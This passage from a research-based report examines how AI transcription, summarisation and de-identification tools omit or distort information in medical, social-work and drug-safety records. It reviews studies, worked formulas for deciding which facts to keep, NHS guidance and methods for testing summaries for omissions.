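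Rickman repeated the test on about 400 artificial case notes and got similar results for both Gemma and Llama 3. But a model's result may not hold for other kinds of text. Rickman cites one study in which Llama 3 was again fairer than Gemma, and another that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found evidence of gender bias in 15 of the 16 studies that had looked for it. But these studies covered very different tasks, including letters of recommendation, so the figure does not indicate how often summaries omit more about women.

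Two studies apply the same kind of swap to medical advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reverses the patient's gender throughout a case and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tests how models prioritise emergency patients, and changes the first name along with the gender while keeping symptoms, vital signs, medication and allergies the same. Because names can also suggest ethnicity, it includes a version that changes the gender but keeps the name. Another version removes both. These tests come closer than Rickman's to measuring a decision, but the decision is a model's recommendation on a test case, based on the case itself instead of a summary.

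Other characteristics are harder to swap than gender. A person's ethnicity may show in their name, religion, first language and family history, and changing all of these could change their actual care needs. Dialect and accent are mostly lost once speech becomes text, so testing their effect would require paired recordings. Rickman recommends similar tests for ethnicity and other legally protected characteristics, but did not carry them out.

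### AI transcription in social work

Many British social workers now use tools that record conversations and draft case notes, like the AI scribes doctors use. Parker reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute's study of these tools, published in February 2026, drew on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland.

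Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, described the findings in a webinar for a Scottish children's care organisation, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Most interviewees said the tools saved time, and some said they halved the time spent on documents. But one tool recorded suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned, an error the social worker noticed and removed. In another example, the social worker wanted the record to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child, but it focused on the weather or somebody's pets. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker who had seen remarks about a cat end up on a child's file.

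Interviews can show that such errors happen but not how often, or whether they affect some groups more than others. Bruff pointed to academic evidence that transcription works less well for people with some accents, people with speech impediments and people whose first language is not English. If so, their transcripts may omit more before a language model summarises them, and swapping words in the transcripts would not reveal these omissions.

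Social workers are responsible for correcting the drafts. Some told the researchers that they read each one line by line, which cancelled out the time saved, while others spent about two minutes. The same webinar covered a University of York experiment in which carers read a description of a care needs assessment. Their opinion of the process fell sharply if the description did not mention a social worker checking the AI summary. This check can catch invented suicidal thoughts, but even a careful one is unlikely to reveal that a woman's summary is vaguer than a man's would have been.

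Councils' own evaluations have focused on efficiency. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) highlights a pilot in Swindon that cut administrative time by 63% and shortened the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. Some of the hour saved may come from not stopping to take notes, but a shorter conversation could also give people less chance to mention a need.

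Bruff said that such evaluations were not producing evidence about the effect on people's care. Rickman's study, the tests of medical advice and the Ada Lovelace interviews did not measure actual care decisions.

Rickman argues that regulators who want fair summaries should require developers or councils to measure bias. The government's November 2026 guidance for England is non-statutory, according to the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), so it cannot impose such a requirement by itself.

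Checking the record later may also be impossible. The legal charity JUSTICE warns that some transcription tools delete the original audio within 30 days as standard (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*). JUSTICE is mainly concerned about invented statements, which a parent could then struggle to disprove in a family court. A parent whose explanation was left out of the record would have the same difficulty proving that they gave one.

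## Automatic removal of personal details from medical records

De-identification software removes information on purpose, whereas AI scribes and summarisers omit it by accident. Hospitals use the software to prepare records for people who are not treating the patient, such as researchers, auditors and officials who monitor drug safety. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use its notes for research if it has patients' consent, gets a waiver from a review board or removes identifying details. Deleger, Molnar and colleagues (2012) note in *Large-scale evaluation of automated clinical note de-identification* that asking large groups of patients for consent is often infeasible.

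A hospital can satisfy the rule by removing 18 kinds of identifier. According to *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008), these include names, phone numbers and record numbers, but also places smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, and ages over 89.

The software first has to find the identifiers. Older programs use lists of names and places and simple patterns, such as "Dr" followed by a capitalised word. Later ones learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers, and classify each word by its context. A large language model can instead rewrite the whole note without the identifiers, but it may also change other words.

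The software then masks each identifier with a bar or a tag, shifts dates by some number of days, or replaces the identifier with a realistic substitute.

### An example note

In this invented note, a woman has Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness on one side of the face.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Edith Bell, 93, of Millbrook, seen 14 July 2025. Bell's palsy since 11 July. Tick bite at Pine Lake on 20 June. Two neighbours have the same symptoms. |
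| Masked | [NAME], [AGE], of [PLACE], seen [DATE]. [NAME]'s palsy since [DATE]. Tick bite at [PLACE] on [DATE]. Two neighbours have the same symptoms. |
| Masked, with dates shifted by 180 days | [NAME], [AGE], of [PLACE], seen 15 January 2025. [NAME]'s palsy since 12 January. Tick bite at [PLACE] on 22 December. Two neighbours have the same symptoms. |
| Realistic substitutes | Carol Hayes, 91, of Dunmore, seen 15 January 2025. Hayes's palsy since 12 January. Tick bite at Sandy Point on 22 December. Two neighbours have the same symptoms. |

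Lyme disease, an infection that ticks spread mainly in the warmer months, can cause the same facial weakness. A reader of the original note might well suspect Lyme disease and might check for other cases around Pine Lake.

Masking removes the name of the patient's illness because it matches her surname. It also removes the place, the season, the three weeks between the tick bite and the palsy, and her age, which a reader checking a drug dose needs to properly estimate how well her kidneys work. Shifting every date by the same amount keeps the three weeks but moves the case to midwinter, when a tick bite seems unlikely. Replacing the details with substitutes produces the most natural text but also the most misleading, because it names an illness that doesn't exist and would send anyone investigating an outbreak to the wrong town.

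The software's only mistake is removing "Bell's". HIPAA's list of identifiers covers the day and month, the town and the age of 93, so software that worked perfectly would remove them too. Studies of over-removal count those removals as correct, and therefore measure only part of the information the reader loses.

### Recall and precision

Developers score de-identification software by two fractions:

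recall = identifiers removed / all identifiers in the text

precision = identifiers removed / everything removed

Redaction software can expose patients by missing personal details (low recall), and it can also delete harmless text (low precision). *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) measured recall and precision on 5,042 reports of suspected side effects of medicines, submitted to the United Kingdom's Yellow Card scheme. The software, which looked only for people's names, removed 155 of the 179 words that belonged to names, a recall of 87%. It also removed 127 other words, so its precision was 55%. Those 127 were only 0.05% of the roughly 263,000 harmless words in the reports.

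Developers usually favour recall because the two errors have very different consequences. A single missed name may identify a patient and oblige the hospital to report a breach, while nobody has to report a missing diagnosis. Suppose a word has probability p of being an identifier, a leak does harm L and the loss of a harmless word does harm H. Removing the word is then the better choice if

pL > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (H + L).

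If leaking an identifier is 99 times as harmful as wrongly removing a word, the software should remove any word with more than a 1% chance of being an identifier. Meldau and colleagues' software kept a word only if its score for being harmless was above 0.9. If those scores are accurate probabilities, that cutoff implies that a leak is nine times as harmful as a wrong removal.

Catching the last few identifiers can mean removing many harmless words. When Meldau and colleagues added handwritten rules, recall rose from 87% to 88% and precision fell from 55% to 26%. By these figures, the rules caught two or three more parts of names and removed about 320 more harmless words.

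Tu, Klein-Geltink and colleagues (2010), in *De-identification of primary care electronic medical records free-text data in Ontario, Canada*, tried instead to stop their program from removing medical information by mistake. It had mistaken "fitness to drive" for a street address and pregnancy histories for postal codes, so they gave it a list of words it must not remove, including drugs, body parts and common medical terms. Precision rose from 72.7% to 91.3% and recall fell from 92.6% to 88.3%, although the second test used more records. A longer list of illnesses named after people made no difference to either score.

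Tu and colleagues also chose to keep dates. They kept country names too, because a patient's travel or ethnicity can matter clinically. They could keep these details because their institute had special legal status to hold identifiable records. An organisation that wanted to share its records more widely might not be able to.

### Clinical details removed by mistake

Precision counts a lost "the" the same as a lost drug name. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025), a computer scientist and a physician therefore reviewed 500 wrongly removed or altered words from each of several tools, including Llama 3.3, an open language model from 2024. The records were 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists and 2,000 hospital discharge summaries, with invented identifiers in place of the real ones. The last column below multiplies the share of reviewed words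 that were clinically relevant by each tool's total number of errors.

| Records | Tool | Words wrongly removed | Clinically relevant share | Estimated relevant losses per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Deidentify (modified) | 18,485 | 4% | 4.0 |
| Letters | ClinicalBERT + Presidio | 29,609 | 3% | 4.1 |
| Letters | Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 18% | 2.1 |
| Summaries | Deidentify | 31,381 | 89% | 13.9 |
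| Summaries | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 53% | 4.3 |
| Summaries | Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 50% | 12.6 |

On the letters, the language model had the highest share of errors that mattered, but it made so few errors that it probably did about half as much damage as the other tools. Most of the other tools' errors on the letters were removals of details about doctors and clinics, which the researchers had chosen to keep. On the summaries, Llama 3.3 lost about three times as much relevant information as ClinicalBERT, but ClinicalBERT had the advantage of having been trained on the collection of hospital records that the summaries came from.

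Depending on the tool and the records, physicians judged that 68% to 87% of the mistaken removals of relevant words could affect diagnosis or treatment. The paper's text describes a similar figure as a share of all wrongly removed words, but its table shows that the figure applies only to the relevant ones.

Aghakasiri and colleagues also tested an automatic measure that checks whether a note would still receive the same diagnosis codes after de-identification. Its results correlated poorly with the human judgments (−0.34 for the letters and 0.04 for the summaries). This is unsurprising, since a note can lose a dose or a test result without the diagnosis changing.

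The Yellow Card study found much less damage. One of its co-authors, an expert, judged that about one report in 160 had lost clinically relevant information, and the software left 97% of reports unchanged. But only 71 of the 5,042 reports contained a name. Software that also removed dates, places and ages would have had far more chances to delete relevant information.

Other recent evaluations give overall scores without counting how much clinical information was lost. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Microsoft's commercial service had a recall of 95% and a precision of 93%, ahead of a 2024 version of GPT-4 on the combined score. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* used BLEU, which measures how closely two texts match, to check whether a small language model had altered the rest of the text.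 The score was above 0.98 out of 1, but a single changed dose would barely affect it. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

### Effects on software and on people

Most research on later use tests whether software still works well enough on de-identified notes, and the results are mostly reassuring. Deleger and colleagues trained a program to find drug names in notes from a children's hospital. Its F1 score was 92.6 on the original notes and between 92.5 and 92.8 on the de-identified ones. The de-identification software had made errors, such as mistaking "Sheehy" in "Sheehy tube" for a person and a pain score of "2/10" for a date, but losing these details would not hinder a program that looks only for drug names.

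Berg, Henriksson and Dalianis (2020), in *The Impact of De-identification on Downstream Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text*, found that de-identifying Swedish records with moderate or high precision made little difference to software trained on them. Low precision did substantial harm, as did deleting every sentence that contained an identifier. Deleting whole sentences would remove nearly a fifth of the sentences in some discharge summaries, according to figures in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*.

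Lost details matter less when medical records are used to train a program, because a program that learns from thousands of notes can learn from one what is missing from another. But a drug-safety reviewer deciding whether a medicine caused one patient's reaction has only that patient's report.

Software that extracts facts from individual notes is in a similar position, with larger losses. Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, had GPT-4 look for pregnant patients with unstable housing. In the original records, it found 90.6% of the 223 notes describing current housing instability. After full de-identification it found 81.2%, missing about 21 more notes. When de-identification left the dates unchanged, it found 83.4%, so most of the loss came from other changes.

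Some of the substitutes changed the meaning of the notes. The software substituted a medical facility or, in one case, a jail for the town where a patient lived. Shifted dates sometimes made a past housing problem look current. Tu and colleagues reduced the risk of misleading substitutes for healthcare facilities by replacing each facility with another of the same type.

Evidence about human readers is scarce. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, a 2010 review, found that none of the studies it covered had examined whether the remaining text was easy to read and interpret. *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De-Identification* (Vakili and Dalianis, 2022) reported that people were less sensitive than expected to errors in de-identified Swedish records. The Yellow Card expert and the physicians who reviewed Llama's errors judged whether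 missing words were important. None of these studies tested whether an auditor or safety reviewer reached a different conclusion when reading the de-identified record instead of the original.

### Visible and hidden removals

Readers can see from a black bar or a tag that something is missing, but not whether it matters. The Yellow Card expert judged each report with the removed words hidden, then again after seeing them. Among reports with a wrongly removed word, he suspected a relevant loss in 22% and found one in 20%. The totals are close, but the published examples include a relevant loss he had not suspected and a suspected loss that was harmless.

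When software replaces personal details with realistic substitutes, the reader gets no warning that the originals are gone. Someone who reads that Carol Hayes of Dunmore fell ill in January has no reason to question the season or the town. Substitute names can also mislead readers about a patient's ethnicity. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a system that matched substitute names to the patient's gender but not their ethnicity.

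The privacy case for substitutes is still strong, because no software catches every identifying word. The discharge summaries that Aghakasiri and colleagues used contained 70 such words on average. If software catches 99% of them and misses are independent, a summary with 70 has a 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 51%, chance of still containing at least one. A missed name is obviously real when every other name is a black bar, but it looks like another invented name when the others have been replaced with substitutes.

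Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, cite research in which human readers failed to recognise about 70% of leaked identifiers hidden in this way. But they warn that an attacker using machine learning could expose about two thirds.

The researchers propose varying the substitutes for personal details within a document. If the software always calls the patient Carol Hayes, a missed real name such as Edith Bell stands out, but it is hidden if the substitute name keeps changing. In simulations where the software missed 0.1% of identifiers, this cut the share of documents with a recognisable leak from 27.1% to 0.1%. Modern language software coped well with the changing names, though some older programs did worse. The researchers did not test human readers, who might struggle to tell whether Carol and Joan are the same patient.

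The tool also puts a notice at the top of each document saying that synthetic text has replaced the personal details. This warns readers not to trust names and dates, but it doesn't show which words the software changed, so they still couldn't tell that "Hayes's palsy" was once Bell's palsy.

Meldau and colleagues preferred a visible tag to substitutes for Yellow Card reports because they thought substitutes would worry readers and be hard to explain to everyone who received a report. This seems right for drug safety, where trusted organisations share the reports and a reviewer may need to ask for the missing detail. Substitutes make more sense for a large collection that many outsiders will use to train software, because more people could exploit a leak and individual details matter less.

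A visible gap can also disappear at the next processing step. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-4, when summarizing emergency visits, invented details to fill some of the blanks that de-identification software had left. A doctor who saw only the summary would not have known that there had been a blank.

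## How to specify what must be kept

A designer can work out what a processing step must keep by starting from the reader's decisions. Suppose a language model will summarise patients' files for doctors who have never met the patients. The designer asks several of these doctors what decisions they make when reading a file, and then which facts would change those decisions.

| Decision | Facts that could change it |
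|---|---|
| Which drug to prescribe | Allergies, current drugs, kidney function, pregnancy |
| Which tests to order | Recent results, including normal ones, and tests already booked |
| How soon to refer the patient | Weight loss, worsening symptoms, treatments that failed |
| What to discuss | Doubts about treatment, trouble taking tablets, living alone |

The right-hand column soon grows too long to read in five minutes, so the designer also has to compare the value of each fact with the time it takes to read.

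### When to keep a fact

For a fact in the source, let p be the probability that it changes what the reader does, L the loss if the reader needed it and the output lacks it, and c the cost of reading it. Leaving the fact out costs pL on average, and including it costs c. The designer should therefore keep it if

pL > c.

All the losses need a common unit, such as seconds of a doctor's time. L is then the time it would be worth spending to prevent the harm. The figures below are invented. Troponin is a protein that a damaged heart releases into the blood.

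| Fact | p | L (seconds) | pL | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | 1 in 200 | 360,000 | 1,800 | 3 | Keep |
| Normal potassium at a routine check | 1 in 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 | 2 | Drop |
| Normal troponin after chest pain | 3 in 10 | 3,600 | 1,080 | 2 | Keep |
| Patient doubts the new tablets are worth taking | 1 in 10 | 7,200 | 720 | 4 | Keep |

Most of these estimates can be badly wrong without changing the decision. The allergy belongs in the summary even if it has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the prescription. The patient's doubt still passes even if the estimates of p and L are both ten times too high. Designers need careful estimates only for facts near the threshold, such as the potassium result, which would pass if p were above 1 in 300.

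The two normal results show why "leave out normal results" is a poor instruction. A doctor who doesn't know about the normal troponin may repeat the test or keep the patient in hospital, while few doctors would need the potassium result. But 20 routine results like the potassium have a combined pL of 12 seconds, so it is worth including "other blood tests normal", which takes two seconds to read and also shows that somebody did the tests.

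The patient's doubt is probably the easiest of the four to lose, because it is not a symptom, a finding or a result. The summary "patient agreed to start tablets" would be true, but the next doctor would have no reason to ask whether the patient is taking them.

The probability p applies only to files that contain the fact. If one file in 10,000 records a dangerous reaction to an anaesthetic, keeping that fact adds a line to read for that file only, so its rarity is no reason to leave it out.

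The formula can go wrong in two ways because it treats each fact separately. A patient's weight today and weight last spring may each change nothing alone, but together they show that the patient has lost nine kilograms. A fever and chills may point to the same infection, so a summary can safely drop either one but not both. Designers therefore have to test some facts in groups. If the facts that pass would still take too long to read, the designer can rank them by pL/c, the loss each prevents per second of reading, and include the highest-ranked first.

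A shorter summary saves time for the doctor or caseworker who reads it, but the person harmed by an omission is usually someone else, such as the patient or asylum applicant. A designer who asks only readers how long a summary should be will therefore tend to set L too low.

### Lists written by experts

The simplest way to decide which facts are important is to have experts list what every output must contain. Medicine already has such lists. The subjective part of a SOAP note, for example, covers the patient's main complaint and its history, medical and social history, current medication and allergies.

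Lists can work well for facts that many readers need. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the set-up with the fewest omissions required every note to state whether the patient had a drug allergy. A required item should also allow the answer "not discussed", because a model with no information to enter may otherwise make up a reassuring finding, as a scribe did in the Ontario tests when it wrote "no masses found".

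A list of required facts will miss any that nobody thought to include. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who loves iceberg lettuce. No sensible list of required medical facts would include lettuce, but it could be critical if the doctor suspects Listeria, a foodborne infection. A broader heading such as "diet" would cover it, but the model would have to decide which foods to mention.

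### Simulating the reader's decision

Schumacher and colleagues tried to judge importance case by case, by simulating a doctor's differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. They worked with conversations between doctors and patients, cut off before any diagnosis, and with AI summaries of the patient's history. GPT-4 carried out each step:

1. It listed up to ten possible diagnoses, using the whole conversation.
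2. It broke the conversation into separate facts and identified those that the summary omitted, wholly or in part.
3. It rated each fact as critical, important or other for reaching the diagnoses. These ratings carry penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.1.
4. It grouped the facts that support or refute each diagnosis by the bodily process they point to. A fact in a group of n facts receives a second penalty of 1/n.

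Each omitted fact counts for the larger of its penalties, and the summary's score is the total:

score = Σ max(i_f, 1/n₁, 1/n₂, …),

where the sum runs over the omitted facts, i_f is the penalty from step 3 and n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the groups that contain the fact. The groups address the problem of overlapping facts. If pain and swelling both point to inflammation, each receives 1/2, because the other would remain. A fact that is the only evidence for a diagnosis receives 1, even if the diagnosis is unlikely.

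In one example, a 49-year-old woman with heart failure complained of tiredness and dizziness. The summary left out her low haemoglobin (scored 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and two cheeseburgers, a trip to the mountains of Vermont and the absence of breathlessness (0.1 each), for a total of 1.8.

Across 118 test conversations, GPT-4's summaries omitted 3.7 facts on average and scored 2.4. Llama 2, the weakest of the eight models, omitted 9.8 and scored 6.5. Dividing each model's score by its number of omissions gives between 0.63 and 0.66, so the better models left out fewer facts, but those facts were no less important on average. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it was judging its own work.

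Schumacher and colleagues had three doctors review 330 of GPT-4's judgments. The doctors agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89% of the time on how important it was. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement, because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance rating already filled in and could agree by leaving it unchanged. On another 51 facts, the doctors agreed with one another about importance only 78% of the time.

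A larger problem is that the simulation covers only one decision. A penicillin allergy rarely helps a doctor work out what is wrong with a patient, so this method would probably give it the lowest rating, although it matters greatly for choosing a drug. The same is probably true of the patient's doubt about the tablets. A designer would have to simulate a prescription and a follow-up visit as well to cover these facts.

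The method can also miss facts that matter only for diagnoses the simulation leaves out. The researchers point out that the trip to Vermont could be critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease. The trip's score of 0.1 suggests that GPT-4 did not connect it with any diagnosis on its list, so the special penalty for unique evidence never applied.

A more direct simulation would be to delete one fact, have the model decide again and check whether its answer changes. Repeating this over many patients would estimate p for the formula, but only for a reader who behaves like the model.

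### Learning from past practice

Software can also learn what matters from what people have kept before, as OmitEHR does with doctors' hospital summaries. This captures habits that experts might forget to write down, and nobody has to specify the decisions in advance. But the software also learns what people habitually leave out, and past summaries reflect what their original readers needed. Summaries that hospital doctors wrote for other doctors are therefore a poor model for summaries meant for social workers.

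### Training on the reader's task

For images, a designer can put the reader's task into the training loss. The ordinary squared error gives a denoiser little reason to preserve a small lesion. Li, Li and Anastasio (2022), in *On the impact of incorporating task-information in learning-based image denoising*, added a direct penalty for making lesions harder to detect:

total loss = λ × image loss + (1 − λ) × task loss.

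The image loss is the mean squared error. The task loss measures how badly a simple numerical observer distinguishes images with a lesion from images without one. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the task loss.

The researchers used small patches of lung CT scans, half of them with a nodule, and added noise to imitate a low dose. They first trained a denoiser on squared error alone. Then they attached the observer to its output and trained the two together, changing only the denoiser's last few layers. All three researchers had worked on the 2021 study that found that a simple denoiser lost information in its last layer.

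When nodules could appear anywhere in the lung, the effect on the usual scores was as follows, with three layers retrained.

| Training | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 1.344 | 0.942 |
| λ = 0.99 | 1.348 | 0.941 |
| λ = 0.3 | 1.361 | 0.939 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1.415 | 0.937 |
| λ = 0.01 | 2.113 | 0.876 |

Before retraining, the observer's AUC was only 0.55 to 0.58, and it was lower for deeper networks. Retraining improved detection at every depth and removed the disadvantage of the deeper networks. Detection improved as λ fell, and was much better at λ = 0.3 than at 0.99. The differences in RMSE and SSIM between those two settings were not statistically significant. Most of the loss in image quality came at the extreme setting of 0.01, where RMSE was 57% higher than before retraining and the images were visibly blurred.

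When Li and colleagues trained the denoiser on images with nodules always in the centre and tested it on images with nodules anywhere, detection fell considerably. It fell much less when they did the reverse. A designer should therefore train on a broader task than the reader is likely to face. Even then, a denoiser trained to preserve lung nodules may still remove signs of a cracked rib.

It is also unclear how much a radiologist would gain. In the tests with central nodules, the observer that most resembles a person improved greatly only at small values of λ, and only with one of the two observers used for training. The researchers tested no human readers. The best evidence that people benefit is still the heart-scan study by Yang and colleagues.

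### Whether instructions are enough

A designer can try telling a language model what to keep. The instruction has to be specific, because a general request for accuracy can make omissions worse.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries from ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for lost qualifiers, the words that limit how far a finding applies. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor reading this would not learn the doses, the length of the trial or that the drug did not affect body mass index.

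The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who the finding applied to, moved from the past tense to the present, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table gives the share of summaries with a broad conclusion, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

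| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across all the models, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Asking the model to work step by step made no significant difference. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76%. Expert summaries of full articles in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times the experts'.

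These percentages probably overstate the harm, because a change of tense is often trivial. In one published example, the summary changes "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats among coffee drinkers to "does not significantly increase" them. In all eight conditions for the four older models, the number of summaries with a newly broad conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Tense may therefore account for much of the result, and a summary written entirely in the past tense could still leave out the doses.

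The accuracy instruction also asked for faithfulness rather than coverage. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test an instruction that named the qualifiers to keep, such as dose, duration and type of patient. Instructions that name required content seem to do better, as the allergy requirement in the study by Asgari and colleagues suggests. But even the set-up with that requirement averaged about two omissions per note, so designers need to give the model the list and also check the output against it.

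The newest models in this comparison date from early 2025, and it seems nobody has published a repeat with the models of late 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, a study from August 2026, gives some indication of what has changed, though it did not compare different instructions. It tested four models on questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false statements in the 75 cases assessed, but they still left information out. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash the least, so a stronger model does not always give more complete answers. The models also tended to omit the same information, which makes a second model less useful for filling the gaps.

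### Safeguards for facts that nobody anticipated

All of these methods can miss something like the lettuce, so a designer also has to give readers a way to recover what the output lacks.

The most important safeguard is keeping the source where the reader can open it. This creates a privacy risk, since a recording contains everything the patient said, including remarks about other people. Limiting who can open it, and for how long, reduces that risk without deleting the recording immediately.

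If each statement in a summary links to the passage behind it, a reader can check the statement in seconds. The Home Office left such links out of its asylum summaries during the pilot. The links mainly help readers catch distortion, but software can also use them to find omissions, by highlighting passages in the source that no statement cites. In a consultation, much of the highlighted text would be small talk, so the software would still need some measure of importance to put the most likely omissions first.

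Marking what the step removed turns a hidden gap into a visible one. Suppose a file contains an account of an old operation that takes 40 seconds to read. It has a 10% chance of changing the doctor's action, and missing it when it matters costs 3,600 seconds. Dropping the account costs 360 seconds on average, and keeping it costs 40. A line reading "2019 operation notes not shown" takes two seconds to read, and opening and reading the notes takes 50. If the doctor opens them only when they matter, the average cost is

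2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7 seconds.

The mark is then far better than either alternative. But if the doctor fails to open the notes in more than about 9% of the cases where they matter, including the full account would have been better. The mark therefore has to describe what is missing, because "Some details omitted" would be true of every summary and doctors would soon learn to ignore it.

Finally, the designer can have the software leave some documents uncompressed. A chest X-ray report of eight sentences takes less than a minute to read, so a summary saves little time and risks losing something. Compression also saves little when most of a document passes the keep-or-drop test. If CARE has to show most of a long hospital record, for example, a doctor might as well read the notes. The software can also quote single passages in full, such as an asylum applicant's explanation for a wrong date or a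 patient's doubt about a treatment, which are usually short.

### NHS England's guidance on AI scribes

Official guidance has concentrated more on checking the output than on specifying what it must contain. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) first came out on 27 April 2025. NHS England leads the health service in England, and the guidance is for organisations that adopt AI scribes. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) and a law firm's summary, Analinkumar and McCarron's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, describe what that first version asked organisations to do:

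- appoint a clinical safety officer and identify the main risks;
- complete the documents that the NHS safety standard for health software requires, including a log of hazards;
- assess the effect on data protection and inform patients about the tool;
- plan how the scribe will connect to existing record systems;
- monitor its performance, including through audits of the notes;
- train staff and remind them that they remain responsible for reviewing and revising its output.

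The first version also said that a product using generative AI to summarise would probably count as a medical device and need registration with the medicines regulator, the MHRA. But a later letter from NHS England and the MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (29 July 2026), told hospitals that some products intended only to transcribe and summarise for a clinician's review are not medical devices. The makers of those products therefore do not have the legal duty to monitor a device after sale, although NHS safety standards still apply to them.

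The third version of NHS England's guidance, published the same day, deals with omissions more directly. It lists "missing critical information" among the possible clinical hazards and suggests asking suppliers for evidence, including evidence from clinicians, of how often their products omit information. It also gives buyers useful questions, such as whether a user can review the transcript after the note is ready, how long the supplier keeps the recording, and whether the summary extracts the original words or rewrites them. But it does not say which answers are acceptable, and it leaves buyers to decide which facts a note must contain.

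The main safeguard is again the clinician's review, which the guidance requires before anyone acts on the output. Clinicians missed many omissions in hospital summaries, so this review is a weak defence on its own.

NHS England's separate data protection document, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (March 2026), makes later checks harder. It says that once a clinician has signed off the summary, "the original recording and transcript could be deleted". Its suggested wording for patients states that the recording will be deleted after the clinician has checked the notes. Deletion protects patients' privacy but removes the only complete evidence of what the note left out. The document allows an exception where an organisation needs the material to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A hospital could use that exception to keep a random sample of recordings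 for audits, provided it tells patients, but a patient outside the sample would have only the note.

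## How to test for omissions

A designer who has decided what a summary must contain still has to test whether the summary contains it. The usual automatic checks are little help because they start from the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that established factuality scores mainly assess whether the source supports what a summary says.

### The direction of the check

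Suppose a family doctor writes a five-sentence letter to a knee surgeon, and software shortens it to four sentences.

| Sentence in the letter | Where it appears in the summary |
|---|---|
| Mr Shah, 58, has had pain in his left knee for two years. | First sentence |
| An X-ray showed moderate arthritis. | Second sentence |
| Physiotherapy has helped a little. | Third sentence |
| He had a blood clot in his lung after an operation in 2019. | Nowhere |
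| He would like to discuss a knee replacement. | Fourth sentence |

A faithfulness check looks in the letter for support for each sentence of the summary. It finds support for all four, so the summary scores 100%. The check can't detect that the blood clot is missing because it only examines what the summary includes. A coverage check looks in the summary for each sentence of the letter. It finds four out of five and reports the clot as missing.

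Coverage is 80% whether the summary drops the sentence about the clot or the one about physiotherapy. But the sentence about the clot is probably the most important one for the surgeon, because a patient who has had a clot is more likely to have another after an operation. A coverage check therefore also needs a measure of salience, such as the one Lin and colleagues built.

Testers can check for omissions by comparing readers' decisions, planting facts, changing facts, or having a language model look for gaps.

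### Comparing readers' decisions

The most direct test is to give some readers the source and others the output, have them all decide the same question, and compare the results. Each reader should see a case only once, because a surgeon who has read Mr Shah's full letter will remember the clot when reading the summary. The tester assigns cases at random so that neither group gets the easier ones.

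Two surgeons who read the same full letter will sometimes disagree, so the tester needs a second surgeon to read each full letter to measure how often this happens. When one surgeon reads the summary instead, only disagreement above that rate counts against the summariser.

A major advantage of this test is that nobody has to list the important facts beforehand. A missing detail that changes a decision can show up in the results even if no expert would have thought to list it, and harmless omissions don't count.

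The main weakness of this test is that it needs many cases. Suppose surgeons who read the full letter disagree about urgency 10% of the time, and omissions raise this to 13% when one of them reads the summary instead. In 200 letters, the tester can expect about 20 disagreements in the first comparison and 26 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. The tester would need about 1,800 letters in each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

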